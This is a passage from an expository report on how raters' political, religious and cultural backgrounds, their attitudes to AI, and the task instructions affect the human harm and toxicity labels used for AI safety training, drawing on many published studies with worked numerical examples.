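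Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who take part are like those who don't. Conservatives who do online tasks might be younger than other conservatives and more used to crude language. If they rate the answer only 0.2 points too low while conservatives in general would rate it 0.6 too low, the weights above leave a net bias of 0.35 × 0.6 − 0.35 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the company would believe it had removed the bias. This is a realistic worry because Prolific samples can differ from the country even when they match the census on age and sex.

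The company could add education and religion to its weights, but each extra trait divides the pool into smaller cells. Three political groups, four levels of religious commitment and three levels of education make 36 cells, so a pool of 100 people would average fewer than three per cell.

### Political bias changes direction with the topic

Sap and colleagues had all 641 of their raters score how offensive and how racist they personally found the same 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing, with no overlap between the categories.

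More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). The raters' racial attitudes were a better predictor than their politics. Scores on a scale that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality had a correlation of −0.51 with how offensive raters found these posts. But conservatives found the posts with swearing more offensive than liberals did (0.17), so they were not more lenient in general.

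Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary labelling work, with 173 raters and 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. This time, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive than liberals did, with a coefficient of 0.143 in a model that allowed for how strict each rater was in general. They also rated these posts as more racist (0.206). The gap was widest for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves.

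Conservatives therefore appear to be more lenient than liberals towards racism against Black people and stricter towards the way many Black people write. But neither study found both differences, which weakens the evidence. Politics was not significantly linked to how offensive the 641 raters in the first study found African American English, or to ratings of the anti-Black posts in the second. Posts in African American English could also contain swearing in the second study but not in the first, so some of the conservatives' reaction may have been to the swearing.

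The pattern was different for misogyny, where right-leaning raters were stricter than left-leaning ones. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 MTurk workers to label tweets addressed to seven public figures. The pool was unusual in leaning right, with 47 right-leaning workers, 39 left-leaning and 23 in the centre. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. Left-leaning workers flagged 28.9% and right-leaning workers 41.5%.

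Hettiachchi and colleagues also had expert labels for comparison. Two members of the team labelled the tweets, and a third, an expert on anti-discrimination law, settled their disagreements. These experts judged 50 of the 140 tweets hateful, or 36%. The share flagged by left-leaning workers was about seven points lower and the share flagged by right-leaning workers about six points higher, so an evenly split crowd would have flagged 35%. This looks like a good example of opposing biases cancelling.

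The two groups' biases had nearly cancelled, but both groups leaned the same way when the same workers were asked a different question. They labelled 15 other tweets by choosing between five types of hate speech and "not hate speech". Left-leaning workers now flagged 45.4% and right-leaning workers 68.1%. Both figures are well above 36%, and an evenly split crowd would have flagged 57%. Having five kinds of hate speech among the six possible answers may have made everyone more likely to flag. Fatigue or practice could also have played a part, because every worker did the tasks in the same order.

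Many individual ratings were wrong even in the first task, where the workers' overall share of "hate speech" ratings matched the experts' at 36%. Half of the workers' ratings of hateful tweets were "not hate speech", and 28% of their ratings of the other tweets were "hate speech". Much of this error was probably noise rather than political bias, and combining the eight to 12 ratings per tweet would remove some of it. Left-leaning workers agreed with the experts more often than right-leaning workers did (70% against 63% in the first task and 69% against 54% in the second). That may not mean they were more accurate, since the experts may have shared their idea of what counts as misogyny.

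Other studies also find that the direction depends on the material. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares how members of a group and outsiders rate content that targets the group. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. In the election study by Wang and colleagues, workers further to the right applied the label "hate speech" slightly more often (a correlation of about 0.14) and "speculation" slightly less often (about −0.07). These correlations come from some 3,000 ratings by only 34 people, so a few people with unusual habits could have produced them.

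These reversals do no damage in a balanced pool if the two sides' biases are equal and opposite on each item, but in a lopsided pool they can hide the damage. Suppose the pool with a net bias of 0.21 rates 500 answers on one topic 0.21 points too high, and 500 answers on a second topic, where liberals are the lenient side, 0.21 points too low. The average over all 1,000 answers is correct, but every rating is off by 0.21. A company that reported only the overall share of safe answers might not notice that its raters were too strict on one topic and missed harms on the other.

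*Are we chasing ghosts?* illustrates the same problem with a simulation in which men and women disagree about which of two comments is toxic. The disagreement is obvious in the ratings of each comment, but when the ratings of both are pooled, men and women appear to rate alike. The paper advises researchers never to pool ratings across comments when looking for differences between groups.

Instructions may limit some of this bias. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other MTurk workers. Several said they followed the client's definition of hate speech even when they disagreed with it, because a client who disliked their work could refuse to pay. One said that without a definition they would use their own idea of hate speech. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal perceptions, so the political differences they found may be larger than those among raters who work from a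 company's detailed guidelines.

### Religious raters and toxic comments

The most extensive evidence on religion comes from Kumar and colleagues, who had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments, and the team counted a comment as flagged if the person called it at least moderately toxic. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each trait changed the odds of flagging a random comment, holding constant the other traits, which included age, gender, ethnicity, education, sexuality, parenthood and experience of harassment.

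The table shows the results for religion and politics. To make the odds ratios easier to interpret, the last column uses an assumed rate of 30 flagged comments per 100 for the comparison group.

| Rater | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Comments flagged per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion not too important | Religion not important | 1.22 | 34.3 |
| Religion somewhat important | Religion not important | 1.57 | 40.3 |
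| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44.1 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 | 30.5 |
| Independent | Liberal | 0.90 | 27.9 |

The more important religion was to raters, the more content they flagged. The odds ratio for the most religious raters was larger than that for any other trait in the model, including being LGBTQ+ (1.64) and having been a target of toxic content (1.48). The difference between conservatives and liberals was tiny and not statistically significant.

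The odds ratio of 1.02 for politics is an average over all kinds of comments, so it doesn't show that politics made no difference. If conservatives flagged fewer racist comments than liberals did but more comments with swearing, as the results of Sap and colleagues would suggest, the two differences could offset each other and leave a ratio close to 1. The ratio would also be close to 1 if conservatives and liberals agreed on everything, and we can't tell from it which of these happened. Religion had a clear effect because religious raters were more likely to apply every category of toxicity, from insults to sexual harassment.

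The share of religious people in a pool therefore affects how many comments it flags. Using the figures in the table, a pool in which 20% are very religious and 80% say religion is not important would flag about 33 of every 100 comments, while an evenly split pool would flag 37. A company that recruits from a platform that overrepresents atheists and agnostics will get more lenient labels than the general public would give, and balancing the pool by party won't necessarily fix this.

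Several features of the study limit how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues asked how important religion was to each person but not which religion it was, so the odds ratios can't show whether Baptists rate differently from Muslims. They also oversampled comments on which people were likely to disagree, which may have enlarged the differences between groups. Some of the religious effect may come from bad language. Religious raters differed most from others on profanity and threats, with odds ratios of 1.60 to 1.88, and raters reported profanity in about half of the toxic comments. Commercial chatbots rarely swear unless asked, so the gap might be smaller for their answers.

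*Are we chasing ghosts?* reanalysed 60,000 of these comments and measured how far a group's disagreement with other raters accounts for split ratings. The measure rose steadily with how important religion was to the raters. However, only the result for the least religious group was statistically significant, so this is weak support for the pattern Kumar and colleagues found.

### Whether religious raters' scores follow severity

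If one group rated everything half a point higher than others, a company could correct for it fairly easily by subtracting half a point. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, by researchers at Google, suggests that religious raters' scores are harder to correct. They reanalysed the comments from Kumar and colleagues to see whether a higher score from a group meant that the comment was more severe.

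The researchers grouped raters by their combination of religion, sexuality and age. They had no independent measure of severity, so they compared each group's scores with the judgement of all the other raters. For each group, they calculated how often the other raters considered a comment severe when the group had scored it 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If a group's scores follow severity closely, those shares might be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If they were 10%, 40%, 45%, 45% and 50% instead, a 4 from that group would indicate hardly more severity than a 1. The team's main measure is higher when the shares rise with each step of the scale and lower when any fall back.

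*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* reports that groups for whom religion was important consistently did worse on this measure. Their high scores were less reliable signs that the rest of the crowd would also see a comment as severe. If so, subtracting a constant from religious raters' scores would not make them match everyone else's. Groups of LGBTQ+ raters showed the same pattern, while raters aged 18 to 24 followed the crowd's view of severity most closely. This may be because the youngest raters knew the slang best, since the comments came from sites that people their age use heavily.

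Results on this measure depend heavily on the choice of reference. A group that notices harm everyone else misses will score badly, and so will a group that uses the scale carelessly. The same paper gives an example from the dataset of AI-generated images introduced earlier. Groups of Black raters followed severity least closely when the reference was the rest of the crowd, but they no longer came last when it was the verdict of trained raters with written guidelines. The researchers suggest that the crowd may perceive severity differently from historically marginalised groups, while the guidelines may cover those groups' concerns. For the toxic comments they used only the crowd as a reference, so it is unclear whether religious raters would also have done better against trained raters.

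The researchers also note that their method can't explain why groups differ, and they warn against using it to exclude groups with low scores. They recommend looking at the items on which a group differs from the crowd to find out whether it has a distinctive view of safety. For a company, the finding is therefore a reason to investigate religious raters' scores but not to discount them.

### From social media posts to AI answers

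Nearly all of this evidence concerns social media posts, and chatbot answers may divide raters less. *Are we chasing ghosts?* also covers ratings of bias in the DICES chatbot conversations. Most of these conversations did not split the raters into opposing groups, whereas many of the social media comments did. The paper suggests this is because developers had already trained the chatbots to avoid unsafe language. Smaller disagreements can still matter for borderline answers, but the odds ratios from Twitter and 4chan are probably a poor guide to their size.

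There is very little evidence on religion. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to record raters' religion or denomination and report how it affects their judgements of whether AI answers are safe. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* includes hundreds of Christians and hundreds of people with no religion, so it could be used to compare those two groups, but its 31 Muslims and five Hindus are too few for reliable estimates.

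The closest recent work is *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of whom work at religious universities, surveyed 1,125 American adults and recorded their religion in 14 categories. Each participant read ten everyday questions, on subjects such as forgiveness, grief and marriage, and said on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would expect an answer to mention religious ideas, practices or leaders. More religious participants expected more religious content, but even the non-religious gave moderate scores.

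Wingate and colleagues then questioned 27 AI models, which mentioned religion in only about 8% of their answers to the 150 questions in the final benchmark. The team had chosen those questions from a pool of 343 because they showed the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' behaviour, so the benchmark exaggerates the typical gap. On the full pool, the models were slightly more likely to mention religion where people expected it (correlation 0.26).

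These results suggest one way religion could affect ratings of chatbots. A devout rater might find an answer about bereavement inadequate if it recommends a therapist and never mentions prayer or clergy, while a secular rater might see nothing missing. But the study did not test this, because its participants rated questions rather than answers, the instructions described a conversation between two ordinary people, and nobody judged whether anything was harmful. A rater might also expect an answer to mention religion but not rate it lower if it didn't.

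### Attitudes to AI as a source of shared bias

Raters may also be biased by their opinions about AI itself. If most people in a pool trust AI, their errors will tend to go in the same direction, and balancing the pool by party or religion may not remove this bias.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether such attitudes affect people's work. They surveyed 3,187 Americans on Prolific about AI and automation. A week later, in what looked like an unrelated task, they invited the same people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's answer, but they had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves. Only 1,230 of the people surveyed took part, so the team recruited others to reach a total of 2,784.

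Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors than those who liked it and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern remained when Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The people recruited without the survey, more than half of the total, behaved like the participants with favourable views of AI, and they are the most like the raters a company would normally hire. Ordinary crowd workers may therefore also tend to give AI the benefit of the doubt, although the researchers did not measure those workers' attitudes.

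The design of the task created another shared bias. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked the AI's answer as wrong, and they marked significantly fewer answers as wrong than the other half did. The extra work presumably discourages liberals and conservatives alike from flagging answers. A company that requires a written explanation for every "harmful" rating but none for "safe" could make all its raters too lenient.

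A favourable view of technology may make raters stricter on some tasks and more lenient on others. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, raters who thought technology had a very positive effect on people's lives were more likely than neutral raters to flag human comments as toxic (an odds ratio of 1.14), and those who thought its effect was very negative were less likely to (0.80). In the other study, people who liked AI were more lenient when checking AI's figures. The findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different attitudes and used different material. Neither had people judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, and there appears to be no comparable experiment that did.

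## The case that a rater's background matters little

Two groups can have different average ratings even if group membership accounts for very little of the variation among individual ratings. Some researchers therefore think the item being rated, the individual rater and the instructions matter far more than a rater's politics or religion.

### What accounts for the variation in harm ratings

The most direct test on AI safety is PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). They had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 requests to an AI assistant at 11 levels of harmfulness, then selected 150 of the results, most of them borderline. One was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Each of 100 Americans from Prolific rated all 150 requests. They had to imagine that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer, then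 score how much real-world harm it could do, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders).

The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in the ratings different kinds of information could explain. Information explains 10% of the variance (an R² of 0.10) if using it to predict ratings gives an average squared error 10% lower than guessing the overall average every time.

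| Information used to predict a rating | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request | 27.3% |
| Rater's traits | 2.3% |
| Rater's traits and interactions between them | 6.9% |
| Features of the request and rater's traits | 30.7% |

The request features covered the kinds of harmful action and effect involved and the values at stake. The traits were ten demographic measures, including politics and the importance of religion, and three summary scores from psychological questionnaires. Interactions allow one trait to matter more alongside another. For example, political differences were more pronounced in combination with experience of online toxicity.

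More liberal raters gave lower harm ratings, as did men and people with more education. The statistical procedure did not select the importance of religion as a predictor, although it was a strong predictor in the data from Kumar and colleagues. This may be because PluriHarms asked what somebody could do with an answer, not how toxic a comment was. More religious raters reacted more strongly to requests involving sexual content, but the effect was tiny.

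Li and colleagues caution that their design limits how much raters' traits can explain, because most of the variation arises between requests. The requests ranged from harmless to extreme, so the ratings would have varied widely even if all the raters had been identical. If all the requests had been equally harmful, the same differences between raters would have made up a larger share of the variation, though probably still a small one. Even if differences between requests produced half of all the variance, removing them would only raise the traits' share from 2.3% to 4.6%, or from 6.9% to about 14% with interactions included.

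More seriously, the trait results come from only 100 people. Each gave 150 ratings, but 150 ratings from one conservative are weak evidence about other conservatives. The trait models did not account for each rater's personal habits, so a few unusually strict people could have made politics appear to have an effect. The model with interactions also fitted 24 terms to those 100 people, so some of its 6.9% is probably due to chance. A modest effect of religion could also have gone unnoticed.

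Older datasets give similar results. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) applied one method to ten sets of ratings of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony, and found that raters' traits explained at most 10.6% of the variance. That maximum came from Kumar and colleagues' dataset of comments, which recorded raters' attitudes and habits as well as their demographics. In the larger set of posts from Sap and colleagues, traits explained 4.5% of the variance and differences between the posts explained another 57%. By comparison, the same kinds of traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

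How much a rater's background matters also depends on what people rate. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, the news item alone explained 13.1% of the variance in how strongly people reacted. Adding detailed information about the raters raised this to 28.6%. Background may therefore matter more when a company asks raters how an answer makes them feel than when it asks what harm the answer could do.

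In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tested whether raters' traits still mattered after accounting for how strict each rater was and how bad each item was. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted only those that stayed clearly different from zero. In two datasets of offensive and hateful social media comments, no rater trait had a clear effect on its own, although one dataset recorded politics and the other religion. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the comments, such as the number of hateful terms. A few traits mattered in combination with the wording. For example, older raters reacted more strongly to hateful terms.

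This kind of shrinkage can also remove small but real effects, and the dataset that included raters' politics had only 262 raters. The result is good evidence against a large effect of politics or religion across all comments, but not against small effects or effects limited to certain topics.

### From group averages to individual raters

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring a person's view from the average of that person's group. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, conservatives rate a request 8 points higher than liberals on average, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 30. If a company picks one conservative and one liberal at random, the conservative will give the higher rating only about 57% of the time.

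Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict individual ratings. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' data. Their basic model learned each person's habits separately. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexuality. A third had the same component but assigned people to groups at random. Predictions using the real groups were not significantly better than those from the basic model or the random groups. For men, the accuracy scores out of 100 were 68.0 with the basic model, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones.

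Adding group membership was unlikely to improve the predictions much in this test, because the basic model had already learned from each person's own ratings. *Beyond Demographics*, a later study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), also predicted the ratings of people who were not in the training data. They used 147,297 ratings from five datasets, including the safety ratings in DICES-350, and trained the language model Llama 3 to predict a person's rating from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education. When the training data included other ratings by the same person, these traits improved the predictions somewhat, and an ID number for the person improved them much more. For new people, the traits made practically no difference.

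The researchers traced this discrepancy to people with unusual combinations of traits. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as precisely as an ID number would, and the model can use it to learn her personal habits. The traits brought no consistent improvement for people with common profiles.

Neither study tested politics or religion, so both are weaker evidence on those traits than on age or gender. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions based on a rater's background, on the rater's earlier ratings, and on a written summary of the rater's values that a language model had inferred from those ratings. Earlier ratings generally worked best, followed by the summary, and background usually helped little. The exception was a survey of political opinions,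 where party affiliation predicted answers well. Party may matter more when raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is politically slanted than when they judge whether a comment is toxic, because the first task is probably more like answering such a survey.

Raters can also fall into camps that don't match demographic categories. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters of one set of DICES conversations into two groups by their inferred values, the grouping preserved 60% of the useful information about individuals and predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping. A company could therefore balance its pool on every trait it records and still have too many people from one camp.

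PluriHarms also found that a person's ratings of some requests help predict how they will rate others. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's ratings for the other 50 were off by an average of 19.6 points. When they gave it the crowd's average ratings instead, the average error was 25.4 points.

### Instructions and question wording

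In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call instructions descriptive if they ask for the rater's own view and prescriptive if they ask the rater to apply a written rule. To compare the two, they divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, and pairs of raters agreed 73.9% of the time. The second group applied detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.20 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time, so the definition did not improve agreement.

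Röttger and colleagues measured overall agreement, not the gaps between political or religious groups, but agreement this high limits how common large gaps can be. If 20 raters split ten to ten on a tweet, only 47% of pairs agree. At most 12% of the tweets could have split raters this way under the detailed guidelines, compared with about half under the descriptive instructions.

However, a rule can hide a bias instead of removing it. Suppose a company's guidelines say that a joke about clergy is harmful only if it encourages violence. Churchgoers and people with no religion would then both label a nonviolent joke about a priest "safe", even if the churchgoers still considered it harmful. Hiring more churchgoers would not change the label, because the guidelines have already decided the question. The two groups' ratings would differ less, but every rating would contain the bias of the people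 who wrote the guidelines.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the guidelines must choose which belief to express, and that this can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the process. But a written rule makes the choice visible, so people who can read it can object. Rules also leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgement. The researchers cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech ratings without eliminating it. No experiment appears to have compared how much the ratings of political or religious groups differ under the two kinds of instructions.

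Changing the question can affect ratings almost as much as changing the raters. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the ratings from *Whose View of Safety?* in *Just a strange pic*. In that dataset, 637 people each judged about 50 AI-generated images. They scored how harmful they found each image, from 0 to 4, and how harmful they thought other people would find it. For 79% of them, the average score was higher for other people than for themselves.

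| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

White raters' average score was 0.34 of a point higher when they were asked about other people instead of themselves. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.39 gap between Black and White raters on the question about themselves. When raters answered for other people, the gap between Black and White raters fell to 0.19, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08. Age made almost no difference to the answers to either question. Raters of different backgrounds may have pictured a similar public when answering for others, though Wang and colleagues could not tell whom they had in mind. Everyone answered both questions about each image, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. A company that asks about "other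 people" may therefore see less disagreement between groups, but its raters will be guessing at harm to others instead of reporting harm to themselves.

Working conditions might also affect raters regardless of their background. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, but they have not yet tested this.

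### How small differences change borderline labels

The share of variance a trait explains shows how well it predicts a single rating, but a company's label usually depends on the combined rating. In the example above, conservatives rated a request 8 points higher than liberals. In a pool with equal numbers of each, party would explain only 1.7% of the variance in the ratings of that request. But if the same gap applied to every request, replacing the balanced pool with an all-liberal one would lower every average rating by 4 points.

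Suppose the company has 1,000 requests whose averages from the balanced pool are spread evenly from 0 to 100, or ten per point. It labels everything at 50 or above "harmful". If every average fell by 4 points, the requests between 50 and 54 would drop below the cut-off, and about 40 labels would change from "harmful" to "safe". In a less extreme pool with two liberals for every conservative, the averages would fall by 1.3 points and about 13 labels would change.

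These numbers depend on how many requests lie near the cut-off. If nearly all the requests were obviously safe or dangerous, hardly any labels would change. If half of the 1,000 averages lay between 40 and 60, there would be 25 per point, and a shift of 4 points would change about 100 labels. Small biases therefore change more labels in a dataset that deliberately concentrates on borderline requests, such as PluriHarms, than in an ordinary sample of chatbot traffic.

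Noise can change more labels than a bias of this size when each request has few raters. With a standard deviation of 30, the average of five ratings has a standard error of 13.4 points, and noise would change about 107 of the 1,000 evenly spread labels. With 100 raters per request, the standard error is 3 points and noise would change about 24. The argument that background matters little is therefore strongest when each request has few raters. But noise changes roughly as many labels to "harmful" as to "safe", so the overall share of safe answers stays about right, while a bias shifts that share in one direction.

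A small average effect can also hide items on which a rater's background almost entirely determines the label. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, all the Black raters labelled an image involving the n-word safe and all the other raters labelled it unsafe, so a company with no Black raters would have seen a unanimous "unsafe" label. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found that raters' cultural zone accounted for only about 5% of the variance between raters, but that roughly 10% of items risked being labelled "safe" even though some cultural group would consider them unsafe.

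## The case that group differences are legitimate disagreement

In the priest joke example, churchgoers gave an average harm rating of 2.5 and people with no religion gave 1.0. Asking more people from either group would not show which group is biased. In the formula x = θ + b_g + ε, we learn only each group's average from a large sample, and that average is the true value plus the group's bias. If the true value is 1.0, the churchgoers have a bias of +1.5. If it is 2.5, the people with no religion have a bias of −1.5. If it is 1.75, both groups are off by 0.75, in opposite directions. All three fit the ratings equally well, because adding an amount to θ and subtracting it from every b_g leaves the ratings unchanged.

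In the formula x = θ_g + ε, each group has its own true value, and there is no common one. Researchers who see group differences as legitimate disagreement prefer this formula for many questions about offence and harm. In their view, calling the churchgoers biased assumes that somebody else's standard is correct, which is what the two groups dispute. The balanced crowd's average of 1.75 would then be a compromise that neither group holds.

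The ratings can't be used to choose between the two formulas, so the case for legitimate disagreement depends on whether the differences are too consistent to be noise and whether they make sense given the values people actually hold.

### From medical sentences to chatbot conversations

The argument spread in AI research through work on medical text. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowd workers and medical experts which relation a sentence expressed between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". In one sentence, patients with kidney failure who received a certain contrast agent showed signs of a rare disease. Some people chose "causes" and others "side effect", and Aroyo and Welty thought both readings were reasonable. Even the experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement can be a sign that a sentence is ambiguous, and that detailed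 guidelines remove this information by forcing people to choose labels they may not believe.

They also drew a much larger conclusion, that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative". Their examples don't support it. In one, the experts marked haemophilia as the cause of a joint disease because they knew it was, while the crowd saw no such claim in the sentence. People disagreed about what the sentence expressed, which doesn't make haemophilia's effect on joints a matter of opinion.

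Anyone who values disagreement still needs a way to remove careless raters. Aroyo and Welty rejected workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and also agreed with no other worker. This rule protects a minority view only if several people in the pool hold it. If only one of 15 raters is Hindu, that rater's answers could look like random clicking.

Criticism of single labels is now common. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and described a "consensus trap" in which labelling practices treat human disagreement as technical noise.

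Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, applied the argument to chatbot safety. They wrote of "diversity" instead of "bias" to avoid assuming that differences between raters should be removed. The DICES-350 set contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The team excluded 19 of the 123 American raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 36,400 overall judgements from 104 people. A companion set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in the United States and India.

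A 2025 reanalysis of the 104 raters' judgements found that Asian raters called 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, White raters 28.7% and everyone else 33.9%. The reanalysis reported the gap between Asian and White raters as statistically significant, though it included only 21 Asian and 25 White raters. It called the percentages "detection rates" and the differences "bias", terms that Aroyo and colleagues had avoided.

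Which group looks biased depends on whose labels are used as the standard. The pool as a whole called about 34% of the conversations unsafe, so by that standard Asian raters were about five points too strict and White raters five points too lenient. But Google's trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and they rated 30% of them unsafe when the crowd's majority had rated them safe. The reverse happened for only 4%. By the experts' standard, the stricter Asian raters probably look more accurate.

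But the DICES ratings reflect more than people's values. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, which covered topics including physical danger, false claims and product endorsements. The percentages therefore mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Later work on the dataset also found that some raters judged the whole exchange instead of the chatbot's reply. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

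### Whether national culture predicts safety ratings

National culture allows a better test, because social scientists have measured countries' values separately from any rating task. The World Values Survey covers attitudes to religion, family, politics and trust in many countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to place countries on a map with two axes, which account for over 70% of the differences between countries in the survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and gay people and wanting a say in political decisions.

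Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and a country for each rater, and found only eight. The datasets covered chatbot conversations, AI-generated images and social media posts, among other material. The team assigned each rater to a cultural zone, a cluster of countries with similar values and history, such as Catholic Europe. When possible, they used the country where a rater was born or had lived longest, since recent immigrants may not share the values of their new country.

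They then modelled each rating as an overall average plus the rater's usual strictness, the item's severity and noise. Next they added the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Finally they added the rater's cultural zone and tested whether this improved the predictions by more than chance would. It did in six of the eight datasets. Neither of the other two was designed to balance its raters by culture. The raters of the AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?* all lived in the United States or Britain, though they were born in 50 countries. In the other dataset, which covered hate speech, 97% of the raters came from one zone.

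The improvement was usually small. Once demographics were accounted for, cultural zone explained an average of 4.6% of the variation between raters. The figure was 18.5% for one dataset of AI-generated images, but raters from each culture had judged a separate set of images, so differences between the images may account for part of it. Without that dataset, the average is 2.7%.

### Items that only one culture considers unsafe

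Saakyan and colleagues also counted the items whose label could depend on a single culture. They divided the map into four quadrants along its two axes and looked for items that people from exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe. A company with no raters from that quadrant would miss the harm in those items.

Most items had only a few raters per quadrant, so the team worked with probabilities. Suppose *k* of a quadrant's *n* raters call an item unsafe. If every possible share of the quadrant's population was equally likely beforehand, the ratings lead to a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the true share. From this the team calculated H, the probability that more than half of the quadrant would call the item unsafe. A quadrant's score is

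S = H × (1 − H of each other quadrant, multiplied together)

An item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5. The team ignored quadrants that had fewer than three ratings or whose raters were all of one gender or one age group. In two datasets, it also ignored quadrants whose raters were all of one ethnicity.

One such item is a comment that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". It comes from a dataset that Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe in *D3CODE*, with ratings of English social media comments by people in 21 countries. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found the comment offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. This gives

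- traditional quadrant: H = 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984
- secular quadrant: H = 0.5⁹ = 0.002
- score for the traditional quadrant: S = 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98

The team counted any rating above the lowest point on the scale as "unsafe", so the five raters may have found the comment only slightly offensive.

The table shows how many items only one quadrant judged unsafe in the four largest datasets the team could analyse this way. CREHate contains English posts rated by people of five nationalities. A dash means the quadrant had no usable ratings.

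| Dataset | Items | Secular, self-expression | Secular, survival | Traditional, survival | Traditional, self-expression | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 887 | 27 | 9 | 85 | 2 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 23 | – | 107 | – | 13.1% |
| D3CODE | 4,453 | 126 | 12 | 289 | 58 | 10.9% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 33 | 92 | – | 49 | 11.1% |

Two smaller datasets add three culturally sensitive items, for a total of 915. The traditional, survival quadrant, which includes India, accounts for 484 of them (53%), so a company that hires only Americans or Western Europeans would miss the largest group.

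Noise could explain a good part of these totals. Suppose people in two quadrants hold identical views and each has a 30% chance of calling a certain comment offensive. The comment would count as culturally sensitive by chance about 19% of the time with five raters from each quadrant, and about 3% of the time with 25. The results also depend on the cut-off score. When Saakyan and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, the average share of culturally sensitive items fell from about 10% to about 3%.

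DICES-990 provides the most convincing evidence, because it has roughly 25 or more raters from each of its two countries. At the stricter cut-off, 7.5% of its conversations still qualify, more than in any other dataset. Indian raters also judged 107 conversations unsafe that American raters did not, while the reverse was true of only 23. If these differences were noise, the two numbers should be similar.

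These 107 conversations less clearly reflect distinctively Indian values, because the Indian raters were stricter in general. The team estimates that most Indians would call 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, while most Americans would call 127 unsafe. People who are more willing to tick "yes" on any question would produce the same pattern without holding a different view of any particular topic. The comment about the Catholic Church fits a divide over respect for religious institutions, but Saakyan and colleagues say the connection between an item and a quadrant's values is not always obvious.

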